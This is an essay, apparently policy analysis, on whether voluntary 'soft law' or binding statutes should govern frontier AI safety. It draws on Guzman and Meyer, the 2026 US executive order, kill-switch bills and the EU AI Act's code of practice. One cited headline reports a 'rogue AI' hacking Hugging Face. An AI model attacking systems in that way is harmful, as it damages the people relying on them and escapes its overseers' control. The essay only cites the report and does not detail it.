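The case for soft law is weaker still when the penalty is a fine. Guzman and Meyer's theory depends on penalties that destroy value, which they contrast with money damages, where one side gains what the other loses. A fine on an AI company mostly moves money to the public treasury. An order to withdraw a model destroys value, which is a good reason to use it sparingly.

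Their third reason is flexibility. States may prefer soft law when today's rule could turn out to be wrong and they want to let one party depart from it without renegotiating. That suits compute thresholds and test methods, which quickly become outdated. But Guzman and Meyer point out that a state may depart from a rule either to get a bad rule changed or to exploit others who still follow it. It is similarly hard for outsiders to tell why an AI developer has weakened its safety framework. The developer may be correcting a pointless requirement or dropping an expensive one, and its announcement will probably read the same in both cases.

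### Repeal, free-riding and remedies

Flexible commitments are easier for everyone to leave, including the parties that others rely on. Guzman and Meyer make this point against the common idea that soft law reduces a state's risk. A developer that stays free to abandon a safety promise has to accept that its competitors can abandon theirs. Likewise, the next president can cancel an executive order in a day. Statutes can also change, but the EU needed new legislation to delay parts of its AI Act.

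Voluntary restraint also invites free-riding. Guzman and Meyer describe the 1909 treaty on the waters along the US–Canadian border, which has lasted because each country knows that if it stops complying, the other will too. That threat works much less well among many parties than between two. If five developers remove a dangerous ability from their models and a sixth sells a model that has it, the five lose customers and the public is still exposed. Retaliating by restoring the ability to their own models would make matters worse. A national law can stop the sixth developer if it does business in the country, but not if it publishes open weights abroad.

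Secrecy causes a different problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government with an unpublished framework takes CBRN risk seriously or ignores it. Officials have good reasons to hide the questions in a weapons test, but far weaker reasons to hide the rules on who takes the test and what happens if they fail.

Someone harmed when a company breaks a voluntary promise usually has no legal claim based on the promise itself. Guzman and Meyer observe that large private firms rarely leave an important final agreement unenforceable, and they would be surprised to see General Motors do so with a major supplier. AI developers presumably insist on enforceable contracts for their chips, so their preference for unenforceable promises about catastrophic risk suggests that they want to be able to abandon them.

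### Pressure behind a voluntary scheme

In June 2026, OpenAI limited its launch although no published law required it to, so a voluntary system can evidently change what a company does. This may not answer these objections, however, because much of the pressure came from Commerce's use of export-control law against Anthropic two weeks earlier. If the threat of similar action made the voluntary request effective, the episode is better evidence for the power of binding law than for that of non-binding instruments.

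Officials' motives for applying this pressure are also unclear. Just Security describes the 2026 order as part of a "Chokepoint State", in which the president governs by controlling access to goods, money and information. Officials can use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. Early access to new models is the valuable good under the order, which gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get it. A law firm advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

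On this account, leading developers cooperate partly out of fear and partly because they gain official approval, a say in the rules and some protection from smaller competitors. Their cooperation is therefore poor evidence of the scheme's seriousness, because companies might join one that did little for safety if it benefited them enough. Just Security is partly making a prediction, though, and concedes that the order may achieve nothing, like many of Trump's initiatives.

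The Foundation for American Innovation argues in a post of 26 June 2026 that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. If that is right, the government took the risk seriously enough to pay attention to it but had no specific standard, so a company that wanted to comply could not have found out how. According to SmarterX, the post's author, Dean Ball, proposes that the government stop judging individual models and instead certify independent auditors, who would check each laboratory against its published safety framework. That would be more predictable, but it would do little about a laboratory whose framework is weak.

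Others accept the criticism but still want the government to have a fast way to stop a release. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide which risks society bears, and that a licensing system might be necessary. It objects that the government acted in June without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold of danger, and only after the model was on sale. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review, and suggests that Congress might also be able to overrule a decision. It wants these safeguards to apply whichever legal authority an administration uses, which would stop officials from avoiding them by using export controls.

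The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act to make certain developers maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The government could order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported.

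The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the American switch. A statute would not ensure that it decided fairly. The James Madison Institute fears that a government with coercive powers could hold models "hostage for political concessions", such as changes to what they say about federal policy. But the administration has already removed two models without such a statute. A law that set conditions and a time limit, and gave a right to go to court, would probably leave it with less arbitrary power than it has now, if the law also stopped it from removing models informally.

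Regulators can act quickly in an emergency and still follow formal procedures. For example, the European Commission can quickly impose interim measures against a model, and the company can still challenge them in court.

If government pressure on developers reflects serious concern about a risk, it should vary with the danger. Officials who cared mainly about hacking would treat two equally dangerous models alike, whoever made them, and would stop pressing a developer once it had fixed the problem. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The government asked OpenAI to limit its launch, though it had no feud with OpenAI comparable to the one with Anthropic, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after citing progress on safeguards. But it never published a standard that would let anyone compare the two models, and the Brennan Center called the action against Anthropic "chaotic". Officials may well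 have been both sincerely worried about hacking and glad to punish Anthropic, and without published criteria, no one can separate the two motives.

### Attaching non-binding detail to a binding duty

A middle position is that non-binding detail works best when it explains how to meet a binding duty. This is Guzman and Meyer's fourth reason for soft law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a binding but vague obligation to control nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 member states when they wrote, publishes non-binding guidelines that specify what the obligation requires. Suppliers can revise the guidelines without reopening the treaty.

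Roughly speaking, legislators fixed a lasting duty in Article 55 and backed it with a penalty, but left out the details of what to look for. The EU's code, which carries no penalty of its own, supplies those details in a list of dangers and tests that experts can update as models improve.

The United States has worked out much of the detail of AI oversight but has not made it mandatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the 2026 order rules out mandatory approval but creates the framework for a workable mandatory system. Congress could require developers to use the testing process that agencies have already set up. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the FRONTIER Act would make other voluntary practices mandatory, including risk-management frameworks and model cards, with requirements that vary by developer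 size.

One democratic objection is that, as Guzman and Meyer acknowledge, a non-binding interpretation of a rule affects everyone subject to that rule, including those who never agreed to the interpretation. Meta declined to sign the EU's code, for example, but the Commission may still judge Meta's safety work against it. The public can also object that it never agreed to the details if companies write most of them. Just Security notes that the 2026 order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Open drafting with independent experts reduces this problem, though legislators still give up some control.

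Another objection is that companies need to know what they can be punished for. If the non-binding detail is not law, a developer can argue that the Commission may not fine it for departing from that detail. It could argue this about the reporting of attacks by its own models, for example. And if the detail is effectively compulsory, legislators should have enacted it. The best answer is to count following the detail strongly in a developer's favour, while still requiring the regulator to prove a breach of the legal duty itself. That makes enforcement slower and less certain, especially while no court has ruled on what the duty means.

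Adding detail to a code also cannot extend the legal duty that the code explains. However carefully the EU's experts describe biological risks, their code cannot cover genetic-sequence models unless legislators add those models to the Act.
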